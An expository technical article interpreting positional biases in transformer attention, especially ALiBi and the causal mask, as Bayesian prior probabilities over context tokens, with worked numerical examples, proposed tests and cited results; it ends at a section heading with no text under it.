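# Positional biases in attention as prior probabilities over context tokens

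## Attention weights, positions and Bayes' rule

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current large language models, uses attention to carry information between positions in a text. At each position, attention gives the available tokens weights that have the form of a probability distribution, and it outputs the weighted average of the vectors those tokens supply. Many models add a number that depends only on the token's position to the score behind each weight. One can read this number as the logarithm of a prior probability, which is how likely a token at that position is to be the useful one before any comparison of contents.

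The idea of a positional prior on attention predates the transformer's success in language modelling. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, describes adding a prior probability over attention so that, between languages with similar word order, words at similar places in the two sentences align more easily. *Gaussian Multi-head Attention for Simultaneous Machine Translation* (2022) uses a prior in a system that starts translating before the source sentence is complete. It treats the ordinary attention weights as a likelihood, multiplies them by a bell-shaped prior centred on a predicted source word, and rescales the product to sum to one. Both works add the prior deliberately and call it a prior. In language models, engineers mostly added positional terms because they worked, and the terms were described as priors only later.

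### What a head computes

A language model first splits its input into tokens, the basic units of text (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). A token is often a word or a piece of one. The model turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel, each with its own learned matrices.

A head computes three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value, from the vector at each position. In *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, Chedid (2026) explains that the query represents the information sought at a position, the key is what the head compares with a query, and the value is what the head passes on in proportion to the weight. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 heads in every layer, and each head uses queries, keys and values of 128 numbers.

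To compare a query with a key, the head takes their dot product and divides it by the square root of the vectors' length. The division keeps the scores in a steady range. If the components are independent with mean zero and variance one, the dot product of two vectors of length 128 has a variance of 128, and dividing by √128 brings this back to one. The result is the content score, s(j) for the token at position j. A model with a positional bias then adds a second number, b(j), which depends on the token's position or on its distance from the query. The sum of the two is the attention logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into weights:

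w(j) = exp(s(j) + b(j)) / Σ exp(s(k) + b(k))

The sum in the denominator runs over every token k that the head may use. The exponential makes each weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to one.

Adding the same number c to every logit leaves the attention weights unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(c), and the factor cancels. Only differences between logits affect the weights. These differences are naturally measured in nats. If one token's logit is one nat higher than another's, its weight is about 2.72 times as large.

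Language models that produce text from left to right also need a causal mask. During training the model predicts every token from the ones before it, so a head must not use later tokens. The mask sets the logits of those tokens to minus infinity, and since the exponential of minus infinity is zero, they get no weight. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) reproduces the single line of code that does this in nanoGPT, a small open implementation of a GPT-style model. *Transformer Dissection* (Tsai, Bai and colleagues, 2019) describes the mask as a filter that picks out the set of keys visible to a query. It treats the softmax as a probability over that set and the head's output as the expected value under that probability.

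### Word order without positional terms

The content score depends only on two vectors, so in a model with no mask and no positional signal, shuffling the tokens doesn't change the score for any pair. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that permuting the input of such a model permutes the outputs in the same way, so each token keeps its output. The vector for "dog", for example, is the same in "dog chased cat" and "cat chased dog". The first layer works only from pairs of tokens, so shuffling its input only shuffles its output. The second layer then receives the same vectors in a new order, and the same argument applies to it and every later layer.

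A causal mask makes attention depend on token order even without positional encodings, as Tsai and colleagues showed for the decoder, the left-to-right kind of transformer. "Dog" can attend only to itself in "dog bites man", but it can also attend to the two earlier words in "man bites dog". The order of the earlier tokens doesn't affect the last token until the second layer. In the first layer, the last token averages over everything before it and gets the same result whatever the order. But each of those earlier tokens has averaged over a different set, and from the second layer on, the differences between them carry information about order.

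Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, looked for position information in small six-layer models whose only source of it was a causal mask. They trained the models on tasks that require order, such as reversing a string of digits, and measured how often a token's vector resembles those of nearby tokens more than those of distant ones. Chance is about 0.5, and the raw token vectors scored between 0.47 and 0.58. After one layer of attention, the trained models scored between 0.80 and 0.95. Untrained models scored even higher, at 0.97 or more, so the pattern comes from the mask, not from training. These are toy tasks with inputs of at most about 22 characters, and the result shows that order is recoverable, not that the mask alone works well in a large model.

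Most language models encode position explicitly. Some add a position vector to each token's vector at the start, and many now use rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with position. Others add a position-dependent bias to the attention logit. This bias is the simplest to interpret in Bayesian terms because it keeps position and content as separate terms in a sum.

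### The source token as a hidden variable

Chedid gives the sentence "The scientist placed the sample in the refrigerator because it needed cooling." The word "it" most plausibly refers to the sample, but the refrigerator is a candidate too, and nothing in the text marks the answer. Suppose that for each query there is one right token to read from, and call it the source token, J. It is a hidden variable that takes one of the visible positions as its value. Three probabilities then come into play. The prior, P(J = j), is the probability that position j holds the source token before anyone looks at the query. The likelihood, p(q | J = j), is how probable the observed query q would be if j were the source. The posterior, P(J = j | q), is the probability of j with the query taken into account. Bayes' rule makes the posterior proportional to the prior times the likelihood, and in logarithms the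 product becomes a sum:

log P(J = j | q) = log P(J = j) + log p(q | J = j) + constant

The constant is minus the logarithm of the query's overall probability. It is the same for every candidate j, and adding the same number to every logit does not change a softmax. A softmax over log prior plus log likelihood therefore gives the exact posterior, even if the constant is unknown. In the attention formula, the positional bias b(j) takes the place of the log prior and the content score s(j) takes the place of the log likelihood, although a query-key score is a log likelihood only under certain conditions. The bias can differ from the log prior by any number that is the same for all positions, so one can recover the implied prior by exponentiating the biases and dividing each exponential by their sum.

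For example, a head might be able to use only three tokens: the query's own (at distance 0), the one just before it, and the one four places back. The content score is highest for the most distant token, but the position biases lower each token's score by half a nat per step of distance, following the linear pattern of the ALiBi scheme.

| Distance | Content score | Bias | Implied prior | Weight without bias | Logit with bias | Weight with bias |
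|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 3 | −2 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 1 | 0.51 |

The exponentials of the biases are 1, 0.607 and 0.135. Dividing each by their sum, 1.742, gives the implied prior of 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. The content scores alone would give the distant token 0.84 of the weight, and adding the bias reduces this to 0.51. Some columns don't add up to exactly one because of rounding.

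The same result can be expressed as odds between the tokens at distance 4 and distance 0. The prior favors the nearer token by 2 nats, or odds of about 7.4 to 1. The content favors the distant token by 3 nats, a factor of about 20. Together they favor the distant token by 1 nat, or 2.72 to 1, which matches the ratio of the attention weights, 0.51 to 0.19, up to rounding.

Here the prior weakens the evidence without overturning it. A stronger prior can overturn it, as in Chedid's example of two sources with query likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.2. Under equal priors, the first source has a posterior probability of two thirds. Under priors of 0.1 and 0.9, its posterior drops to 0.18, although its likelihood is still twice that of the second source.

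Multiplying probabilities gives the same answer as adding logits. Bianchessi, Aguirre and colleagues (2025) prove in *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* that whenever the logit is a content term plus a positional term, the attention weight is the product of two softmaxes, one over each term, up to a normalising factor. Multiplying the implied prior by the weight without bias in each row of the table gives 0.024, 0.040 and 0.066. Dividing these products by their sum, 0.129, returns the attention weights 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51.

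Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, also derives the formula, but without a hidden variable. The problem is to choose weights that put as much as possible on high-scoring keys, subject to a penalty for departing from a given distribution π. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The unique best weights are proportional to π times the exponential of the scaled score, which gives ordinary softmax attention when π is uniform. Litman calls the general rule PriorSoftmax and interprets it as Bayes' rule, but the derivation assumes nothing about where queries come from, so a head could satisfy the rule without having a source token to infer.

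His version adds the prior's term to the raw dot product, before the division by the scaling factor, so the bias there is the log prior multiplied by that factor. In a head with vectors of length 128, the factor is about 11.3, and a bias of −2 on the content score corresponds to one of −22.6 on the raw dot product. Exponentiating −22.6 without first dividing it by the factor gives a far steeper prior than the head has.

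### The mask as a prior

The causal mask fits the same scheme because it also adds a number to each logit, zero for visible tokens and minus infinity for later ones. Exponentiating and normalising these numbers, as Bianchessi and colleagues do, gives a query at position i an implied prior of 1/i on each of the i visible tokens and zero on later tokens. A model with a causal mask and no other positional term therefore has a uniform implied prior over the visible tokens. In the example, removing the biases leaves a prior of one third on each token, and the weights of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84 are the posterior under that prior.

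The mask's zeros differ from small prior probabilities because no evidence can raise them. A large enough content score can outweigh any finite bias, but it cannot outweigh the mask. Suppose a fourth token stands one place after the query and has a content score of 5. In a head without bias or mask, it would get 0.86 of the weight. With the mask it gets none, however high its content score.

The uniform weight 1/i depends on the query's position, so the mask gives the weights some information about absolute position even when every logit depends only on distance. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trace this to the softmax denominator, which has more terms for later queries. How long the dependence lasts is determined by the bias. With no bias, the sum of exponentiated biases is the number of visible tokens, which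 grows without limit. With a penalty of half a nat per step, the sum approaches 2.54 and reaches 2.52 by the tenth token. Ruscio and colleagues found most of the absolute-position signal in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models within the first 25 tokens. A sum that soon levels off would produce this pattern, though part of the signal comes from the token vectors rather than the mask.

The other qualification is that an implied prior applies to a single head and does not carry over to the model as a whole. Even if every head has a uniform prior, tokens do not have uniform influence through the network. Suppose there are three tokens and two layers, each head averages equally over the current and earlier positions, and we ignore everything else a layer does. After the first layer, the second position holds half of token 1 and half of token 2, and the third holds a third of each token. After the second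 layer, the last position draws 0.61 of its content from token 1, 0.28 from token 2 and 0.11 from token 3. Earlier tokens have more influence because they are included in more of the averages. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that, in general, the mask increases the influence of early tokens as layers accumulate, and that this works against the decay with distance that a positional scheme produces within each layer.

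Even for a single head, any finite numbers added to the logits form a probability distribution once exponentiated and normalised, so they can always be read as a prior. The weights also do not determine how much of a logit is prior and how much is evidence. A head with no bias and content scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 would produce the same weights as the head in the table (0.19, 0.31 and 0.51), but from a uniform prior and weaker evidence. Chedid cautions for related reasons that a structural resemblance to Bayesian averaging does not make attention weights posterior probabilities.

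Reading the positional bias as a prior becomes informative when data can contradict it. The implied prior is 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08 at distances 0, 1 and 4, and we can test it by counting how often the useful token is at each distance. This test is valid only if the content score measures the query's evidence and nothing else.

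## What the query-key score must be for the bias to be a prior

If the positional bias is a log prior, the query-key score must be a log likelihood, up to an additive constant shared by all candidate tokens. Whether the score meets this condition depends on how queries are distributed when a given token is the source. The attention formula doesn't specify this distribution, so a Bayesian derivation must start by assuming one.

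### Queries scattered around keys

The usual assumption is that a query resembles the key of its source token. In the version that Chedid works through, the query equals the source token's key plus Gaussian noise, with the same variance σ² in every component and for every candidate. The log likelihood of candidate j then falls with the squared distance between the query q and the key k(j):

log p(q | J = j) = −‖q − k(j)‖² / 2σ² + constant

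Multiplying out the square gives

log p(q | J = j) = q·k(j) / σ² − ‖k(j)‖² / 2σ² − ‖q‖² / 2σ² + constant

The term with ‖q‖² is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in the softmax. If σ² equals √d, where d is the number of components in the query and key vectors, the first term equals the content score. The middle term doesn't cancel, and it penalises keys with a large norm (geometric length) because such a key can have a large dot product with a query that is far from it.

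Ordinary attention has no such penalty, but Chedid gives two conditions under which its weights are still the exact posterior. In the simpler case, all keys have the same norm and the prior is uniform, so the penalty is the same for every token and drops out. In the other, the prior is proportional to exp(‖k(j)‖² / 2σ²), which cancels the penalty for any set of keys. This is a legitimate prior, since it is positive, sums to one and doesn't depend on the query. But it favours tokens with large keys, and the size of a token's key need not be related to its position.

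In a head with a positional bias, the attention weights are exact posterior probabilities if the log prior is b(j) + ‖k(j)‖² / 2√d, up to a constant. Exponentiating the biases alone recovers this prior only if the key norms are equal. If the key components are independent normal variables with variance one, the squared norm has a standard deviation of √(2d), so the key-norm term has a standard deviation of 0.71 nats for any d. In the three-token example, biases of half a nat per step gave the token at distance 4 a prior of 0.08. If that token's squared key norm is one standard deviation above the other two, the matching prior is 0.15. The attention weights are the same in both cases, because the token's likelihood falls by the same factor as its prior rises, relative to the other tokens.

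Suppose instead that the true prior is uniform and the key norms differ by that amount. Two tokens with equal content scores get equal attention weights, while the true posterior gives the one with the larger key only 0.33. Chedid bounds the resulting error in a head's output by twice the largest value norm times the total variation distance between the attention weights and the posterior, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The distance is 0.17 here, so the error is at most about a third of the largest value norm.

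Chedid takes the Gaussian construction, including the prior that depends on key norms, from *Probabilistic Attention for Interactive Segmentation* (2021), a paper by Gabbur, Bilkhu and Movellan on marking out objects in images with a user's help. Their model picks a hidden memory unit according to a prior, then draws both a query and a value from that unit's Gaussians. In their model, attention infers the most probable value given the query, whereas Chedid's computes the average value under the posterior. In *Attention as Implicit Structural Inference* (2023), Singh and Buckley combine this mixture account with earlier accounts based on alignment and on Hopfield networks, a kind of associative memory. In the preprint *Attention* (2023), they describe soft attention as an exact calculation in an implicit probabilistic model. They suggest designing new mechanisms by changing the model's structural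 prior, and adding a positional bias is one such change.

The size of the key-norm term depends on the assumed noise, which can't be determined from the attention weights. With d = 128, setting σ² to √d means a noise variance of about 11.3 in each component, although the keys' own components have a variance of only one. A model with less noise can produce the same content scores but imply a different prior, if its query is a shrunken copy of the key. With a noise variance of one, the copy is k(j)/√d and the penalty is ‖k(j)‖² / 2d. A change of one standard deviation in the squared norm then changes the penalty by 0.06 nats instead of 0.71.

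In both models, the likelihood for each candidate source must sum to one over all possible queries. The softmax does not guarantee this, because it normalizes over candidates for the query that occurred. Exponentiated content scores can serve as likelihoods only if multiplying them by some factor that depends on the query alone gives every candidate the same total over queries. If the totals differ, the prior has to account for the difference.

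The key-norm term disappears if the query is fixed and the tokens are random. Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025) study such a task in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*. Each example is a sequence of random token vectors, and a hidden index picks one of them uniformly at random. The number to predict depends only on that token. In one variant, the chosen token differs from the rest only in that its mean is shifted along a hidden direction, which acts as the query. The log evidence for token j is then √ν·χ(j) − ν/2, where χ(j) is the token's projection on the hidden direction and ν is the signal strength. The ν/2 is the same for every token, whatever its norm, so it cancels.

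Duranthon and colleagues prove that softmax attention reaches the Bayes risk on this task, the lowest average error that any method can achieve. Linear attention, which replaces the exponential with a linear function, does not. If the index fell more often on some positions than on others, Bayes' rule would add the log of each position's probability to its score. A positional bias equal to that logarithm would then be an exact log prior, with no condition on key norms. The task uses Gaussian tokens and a single layer with no learned queries, so the proof shows only that attention can perform exact source inference.

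### The same formula without a hidden source

A head's weights can also be the answer to an optimisation problem, as in the derivation by Litman. Litman and Guo (2026), in *You Need Better Attention Priors*, build on the same result for any reference distribution π. With scores already divided by the scaling factor, the problem is to choose weights p that maximise

Σ p(j) s(j) − KL(p ‖ π)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Written out, the divergence is Σ p(j) log p(j) − Σ p(j) log π(j). The sum with log π(j) is linear in p, so it can join the scores, and the objective becomes

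Σ p(j) [s(j) + log π(j)] − Σ p(j) log p(j)

The last term, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the weights, which measures how even they are. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(j) to zero, with the weights constrained to sum to one, gives log p(j) = s(j) + log π(j) + constant, so the weights are the softmax of s(j) + log π(j). The solution is unique because entropy is strictly concave.

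In the three-token example, the weights with the bias have an expected score of 1.83 and a penalty of 0.70, for a net value of 1.13. The weights from content alone have a higher expected score, 2.65, but also a higher penalty, 1.78, for a net value of 0.87. Using the prior itself as the weights gives no penalty but an expected score of only 0.58.

The distribution π is a reference point here, not a belief about a hidden source, and departing from it has a cost. Litman even derives the linear distance bias of ALiBi without a reference distribution, by charging a fixed price for each step of distance. Bayes' rule is a special case. If the scores are log likelihoods, the objective equals

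log p(q) − KL(p ‖ posterior)

and since log p(q) doesn't depend on the weights, the best choice of p is the posterior.

Theorem 1 of Bianchessi and colleagues assumes even less. It needs only an additive logit, and the factor that multiplies its content and position softmaxes is

Z = (Σ exp(s(k))) (Σ exp(b(k))) / Σ exp(s(k) + b(k))

Z is the same for every token but changes from query to query. In the three-token example, the products added up to 0.129, so Z is 1/0.129, or about 7.7. If we draw one token from the content softmax and, independently, one from the position softmax, 1/Z is the probability that both draws give the same token. The attention weights are the distribution of that token, given that the draws match.

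Bianchessi and colleagues define the attention weight as a joint probability of a token's content and its position, with Z accounting for the dependence between the two. A conditional probability seems a better description, since the weights for a given query always sum to one. The content softmax also sums to one over tokens, so it is not a likelihood. Under the Gaussian model with equal key norms, it is the posterior that follows from a uniform prior. The theorem is an identity about exponentials, so it holds for any additive bias, even one unrelated to where useful tokens are. Bianchessi and colleagues use their formulas to build biases whose shape the model learns, and Litman and Guo do the same with theirs.

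A model can also have a hidden source without a prior. Chedid's direct conditional model sets the probability that token j is the source, given the query and the keys, equal to the attention weight. It does not model how queries arise. *Structured Attention Networks* (2017) also specifies the distribution directly, using a conditional random field, which assigns probabilities to hidden variables and takes its inputs as given. This lets attention select whole segments or subtrees of a sentence instead of single tokens. When the distribution is defined directly, the head's output is still an average over an uncertain source, but calling the positional term a prior adds nothing, because it is just one of the features that raise or lower a source's probability.

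### Word alignment, where the posterior is literal

IBM Model 2, a statistical machine translation model from the early 1990s, has separate parameters for the prior and the likelihood. It links each word of a translation to one word of the original sentence, and the links are hidden. The prior is the probability that the word at position i of the translation comes from position j of the original, given the lengths of the two sentences, and it sums to one over j. The likelihood is the probability of the translated word given the original word it is linked to. For each original word, these probabilities sum to one over the vocabulary of the other language. The posterior probability of a link is the product of its prior and likelihood, divided by the sum of such products over all positions in the original.

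Dyer, Chahuneau and Smith (2013), in *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Reparameterization of IBM Model 2*, replaced the table of position probabilities with a formula. They reserve some probability for words with no counterpart and make the rest proportional to exp(−λ |i/m − j/n|), where i is a word's position in a translation of length m and j is a word's position in an original of length n. The prior is highest when the two words are at the same relative position in their sentences, and λ determines how fast it falls as their relative positions differ. The logarithm of the prior falls linearly with this difference, as a linear distance bias does with distance.

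For example, "the white house" translates to "la maison blanche". If λ = 4 and we ignore words without a counterpart, the prior for "maison", the second word of three, is 0.17 on "the", 0.65 on "white" and 0.17 on "house". With made-up probabilities of producing "maison" of 0.01 from "the", 0.02 from "white" and 0.8 from "house", the posterior is 0.90 on "house" and 0.09 on "white". The log-odds of "house" over "white" are −1.33 nats from the prior plus 3.69 from the translation probabilities, or 2.36 in total.

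The arithmetic is the same as in an attention head, but here no part of one factor can be moved into the other. Doubling all the translation probabilities of "house" would make them add up to more than one, whereas a head's content scores don't have to add up to a fixed total over the possible queries. The training data also help to separate the factors, because the same word pairs appear at many positions and the same positions hold many word pairs.

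### Any bias is a prior of some kind

Without that constraint, one could object that the Bayesian reading can't be wrong. Any set of finite biases implies a prior. For example, an engineer could add three nats to the logit of every token whose distance from the query is a prime number. Exponentiating and normalising these biases would produce a valid probability distribution, but nobody would conclude from it that useful tokens tend to be at prime distances.

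The objection also applies to the split between prior and evidence. For each token j, one can add any number c(j) to the log prior and subtract it from the log likelihood. This leaves every logit the same, apart from a shared constant when one rescales the prior to sum to one, so the attention weights stay the same for every query. With n visible tokens, one can therefore choose n − 1 numbers freely without changing what the head does. The key-norm prior is an example, with c(j) equal to ‖k(j)‖² / 2√d. One could equally make the prior uniform and count the positional bias as evidence.

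It is also doubtful that there is always a single source token to have beliefs about. Chedid points out that moving attention weight δ from one token to another changes the head's output by δ times the difference between their value vectors. If the two vectors are equal, the output stays the same. Training adjusts a model only through its predictions, so in that case it does not favour attention weights that single out one of the two tokens as the right source.

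Any head's biases imply some prior, so finding one is not evidence for reading the biases as a prior. That reading could still be correct, but supporting it requires specifying what the prior and the likelihood refer to outside the head, and then checking whether the head's numbers match.

### Attention as routing

Another criticism accepts that transformers perform Bayesian inference but places it in a different part of the network. Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, argues that attention is a lookup. In his construction, each token stands for a proposition and holds the probability that the proposition is true. The query encodes the index of a neighbouring token, the dot product peaks at the key with that index, and the head fetches the neighbour's probability. The feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, then performs the inference by adding the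 log-odds of the fetched probabilities. For example, two independent pieces of evidence that support a proposition with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 have log-odds of 1.39 and 0.85, which sum to 2.23, or a probability of 0.90. On this account, a prior belief about the proposition belongs in the feed-forward layer, and a positional bias in attention can at most help the head find the right token.

Coppola gives a computer-checked proof that a transformer with these weights computes exact posteriors when the links between propositions form a tree. The proof requires feed-forward layers that use the sigmoid function. A transformer he trained with the more common ReLU function came within 0.00075 of the exact posteriors on average, but he notes that the trained model's internal quantities need not match those in the proof. He also claims that every sigmoid transformer, even one with random weights,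 performs a form of this inference on some implicit graph. This claim has the same problem as the implied prior, because the weights define the graph and so some graph always fits.

A defender of the positional prior can reply that fetching from a known address needs no prior, but the address is often uncertain, so choosing where to read is an inference. In the task of Duranthon and colleagues, the softmax weights only determine where to read, and they are exact posterior probabilities. Lookup is the limiting case in which the evidence for one token is overwhelming. A bias of 2 nats against a token lowers its weight from 0.99995 to 0.9997 if it leads its only rival by 10 nats of content score, but from 0.73 to 0.27 if it leads by 1 nat. A positional prior therefore matters mainly in heads whose content scores don't strongly favor one token.

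The two accounts also concern different hidden variables, and a network could do both kinds of inference. Coppola's inference is about whether propositions are true. The Buckley Lab's announcement of Singh and Buckley's paper (2023) describes attention as inference over possible adjacency structures, meaning which tokens connect to which.

Even exact posterior weights wouldn't make the whole model Bayesian. Attention averages the value vectors and then processes the average, while Bayesian prediction works out what each source would imply and then averages the results. Chedid illustrates the difference with two equally probable values, −1 and 1, and a later step that squares its input. Averaging first gives 0, and squaring first gives 1. The claim about priors is therefore best limited to a head's weights.

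### Four tests

A log prior over the source's position must enter the logit in a particular way and match certain facts about the text. This gives four tests that an arbitrary bias could fail.

Position must have an additive effect on the logit, meaning that moving a token from one distance to another changes its logit by the same amount, whatever the token is. If moving "sample" from distance 1 to distance 4 lowers its logit by 1.5 nats, the same move must lower the logit of "refrigerator" by 1.5 nats. If the changes differ, position interacts with content, and no single distribution over positions describes the head. Rotary embeddings violate this condition by construction because, as Litman and Guo point out, the strength of their positional effect depends on the norms of the query and the key. Doubling a query's norm doubles every difference that position makes to its logits. ALiBi's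 added term satisfies the condition, but a head that uses it can still violate it, because token vectors in deeper layers carry information about position that can enter through the content score.

A prior is set before the query is observed, so the positional part of the logit must not depend on the query's content. It may depend on the query's position, since distance does, and in Chedid's formulation it may also depend on the keys. A head can pass the additivity test for each query separately and still fail this condition, for instance if the positional part favours the previous token for some queries and the start of the text for others. Such a head may still be doing sound inference, but the query would then carry information about the position of its source, and that information belongs in the likelihood.

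For the bias to be a prior, one nat of evidence must offset one nat of bias. The softmax adds the content score and the bias, so a unit of one always offsets a unit of the other, but we need to test whether a unit of content score is a nat of evidence. A context that makes one token ten times as likely to be the source as another should raise the difference between their content scores by 2.30, enough to offset 4.6 steps of distance at half a nat per step. If the content scores are twice the true log likelihoods, the head in effect squares the likelihood, and position counts for too little. The optimum that Duranthon and colleagues find has the right scale as well as the right direction, with a multiplier set by the strength of the signal. Litman and Guo add the log prior without dividing it by √d, so that it doesn't shrink relative to the content scores in larger heads.

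The implied prior must be calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the source is at each position. In the setting of Duranthon and colleagues, with three tokens, a target of variance one and no clue to the source in the tokens' contents, equal weights have a mean squared error of 0.67 wherever the source tends to be. The weights 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08 reduce the error to 0.54 if the source follows that distribution, but raise it to 0.79 if the source is equally likely to be any of the three. A wrong prior can therefore be worse than equal weights. Testing calibration requires a measure of usefulness that doesn't come from the attention weights, because otherwise the weights would be checked against themselves. One such measure is how much worse a prediction gets when a token is removed.

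The KL-penalty derivation and Bianchessi and colleagues' theorem require only an additive logit, so they can't show whether a head passes the other three tests. A head that fails only the calibration test still has a prior, though a mistaken one. If the logit isn't additive, there is no single prior to compare with the data.

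## ALiBi as an exponential prior over distance

Attention with Linear Biases, or ALiBi, is one of the simplest positional biases. It lowers a token's attention logit by a fixed amount for every position between the token and the query. *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021) proposed it so that language models could be trained on short texts, which takes less compute, and then run on longer ones. BLOOM, MPT and Baichuan-13B are among the models that adopted it.

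### The formula and its slopes

For a query at position i and a visible token at position j, the bias is

b(j) = −m (i − j)

where m is the head's slope. In a model with eight heads per layer, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. With n heads, the first slope is 2 to the power −8/n, and multiplying by the same number gives each of the others, so a layer with 16 heads starts at 0.71 and also ends at 1/256. The slopes stay fixed during training. The model adds no position vectors to its tokens, so it gets all its information about order from these biases and the causal mask.

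The head divides the dot product by √d before adding the bias, so the bias is not scaled. A slope of 1/2 therefore lowers the log prior by half a nat per token of distance, whatever the head dimension d.

Press and colleagues chose the slopes by hand after trying about ten sets on a corpus of Wikipedia articles. The best sets had slopes between 0 and 1, with more of them close to 0. Slopes drawn at random from an exponential distribution sometimes worked well, but the results varied a lot. Slopes learned in training did not extrapolate well. The chosen set later worked without changes on books and on a much larger web corpus. This is evidence that the slopes are robust, but not that they match how far back useful tokens are, which nobody measured when choosing them.

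### The implied prior

Let t be the distance from the query, and let r = exp(−m). Exponentiating the biases gives 1, r, r², r³ and so on, so each step back multiplies the prior by the same factor. A query at position i has i visible tokens, at distances 0 to i − 1, and dividing by the sum of their exponentials gives

P(t) = (1 − r) rᵗ / (1 − rⁱ)

The ALiBi prior is a geometric distribution over distance, cut off at the start of the text. Bianchessi and colleagues describe it as a Laplace distribution with scale 1/m, multiplied by the uniform prior of the causal mask. A Laplace distribution is continuous and falls off exponentially on both sides of its peak. The mask removes one side, and token positions are whole numbers, so the result is a one-sided geometric distribution.

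The prior halves every (ln 2)/m tokens. For each of the eight slopes, the table lists this distance, the prior on the query's own token in a long text, and the penalty at a distance of 1,000 tokens.

| Slope | Half-distance (tokens) | Prior on the current token | Penalty at 1,000 tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4 | 0.39 | 500 |
| 1/4 | 2.8 | 0.22 | 250 |
| 1/8 | 5.5 | 0.12 | 125 |
| 1/16 | 11 | 0.061 | 62.5 |
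| 1/32 | 22 | 0.031 | 31.3 |
| 1/64 | 44 | 0.016 | 15.6 |
| 1/128 | 89 | 0.0078 | 7.8 |
| 1/256 | 177 | 0.0039 | 3.9 |

With a slope of 1/2, the nearest ten tokens hold 99% of the prior probability, while a slope of 1/256 spreads that 99% over the nearest 1,179. Near the start of a text, the limited number of visible tokens affects the prior more than the slope does. In the head with slope 1/256, a query with only ten visible tokens has an almost uniform prior, which falls from 0.102 on its own token to 0.098 on the first token of the text.

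The last column of the table also gives the amount of evidence that a token 1,000 positions back needs to match the current one. In the flattest head, its content score must be 3.9 nats higher, or odds of about 50 to 1, which ordinary content scores can easily provide. In the steepest head, it must be 500 nats higher, or odds of about 10²¹⁷ to 1, which is far more than they can provide. If queries and keys have 128 components, each with a variance of one, the vectors have a length of about 11.3, and content scores lie between −11.3 and 11.3. Two tokens' scores can then differ by at most 22.6 nats, which offsets 45 tokens of distance in the steepest head and about 5,800 in the flattest. Training can produce longer vectors, but they would have to be several times longer to offset 1,000 tokens of distance in the steepest head.

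### Running on longer texts than in training

In their main experiments, Press and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the words that come next. They trained 16-layer models on Wikipedia text in segments of 512 tokens and tested them on longer segments. With sinusoidal position vectors, the method of the original transformer, perplexity rose from 20.05 at 512 tokens to 406 at 15,512. With rotary embeddings it rose from 20.07 to 79. With ALiBi it fell from 19.73 to 18.31. At 3,072 tokens the ALiBi model scored 18.40, better than the 18.67 of a sinusoidal model trained on segments of that length.

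Most of ALiBi's improvement came by 3,512 tokens, where perplexity was 18.40. Another 12,000 tokens lowered it by only 0.09. The implied prior explains why. Even in the flattest head, a token 3,512 positions back has a prior about a million times smaller than the current token's, so adding more distant text hardly affects the weights and can neither help nor harm much.

Press and colleagues attribute most of ALiBi's gain on long inputs to how the test text is split. They cut it into separate segments, and the first tokens of each segment are hard to predict because they have almost no context. With segments of 512 tokens, about a fifth of the predictions have fewer than 100 tokens of context, compared with 3% for segments of 3,072. Longer segments therefore lower perplexity even if the model uses only nearby tokens.

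In a larger test, with 1.3 billion parameters and 461 gigabytes of text, an ALiBi model trained on 1,024 tokens reached a perplexity of 8.92 on segments of 2,048. A sinusoidal model trained on the full 2,048 for the same time reached 9.01 and used more memory. When both trained and ran on 2,048 tokens, the scores were 8.84 and 8.83, so at this scale the exponential prior reduced the memory needed for training but did not improve predictions at equal length. The gains from longer segments also ended sooner than in the smaller test. A model trained on 512 tokens reached its best perplexity, 9.3, at about twice that length, and its perplexity rose to 9.54 at 2,048.

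### A constant chance that older text stops mattering

The geometric distribution is the only memoryless distribution over whole-number distances. If we search backwards from the query and have not found the source token in the first t positions, the chance that it is the next one is 1 − exp(−m) for a slope of m, whatever t is, until the search reaches the start of the text. This chance, called the hazard, is 39% per token for a slope of 1/2 and 0.39% for a slope of 1/256.

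We can picture the hazard as a break in the text that makes everything before it irrelevant. If a break falls between any two neighbouring tokens independently with probability 1 − exp(−m), the probability that no break separates the query from a token at distance t is exp(−mt). ALiBi's prior is correct if breaks occur at this constant rate and all tokens since the last break are equally likely to be useful.

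A stream of short, unrelated messages could have a nearly constant hazard if a message is no more likely to end after its hundredth word than after its third. In most prose and code, the hazard falls with distance, because something that has already mattered for 500 tokens will probably matter for the next 500. A contract defines its terms on the first page and relies on them on the last, and a program may import a library once and call it throughout. A prior with a constant hazard therefore gives old text too little weight. Breaks also cluster at the ends of sentences and paragraphs, which a bias based on distance alone can't locate, but forget gates in recurrent models can respond to them. *Selective Rotary Position Embedding* (Movahedi, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) describes how these gates multiply along the text to attenuate older tokens. If every gate had the value exp(−m), their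 product over t tokens would be exp(−mt), as in ALiBi.

### The prior as a mixture of windows

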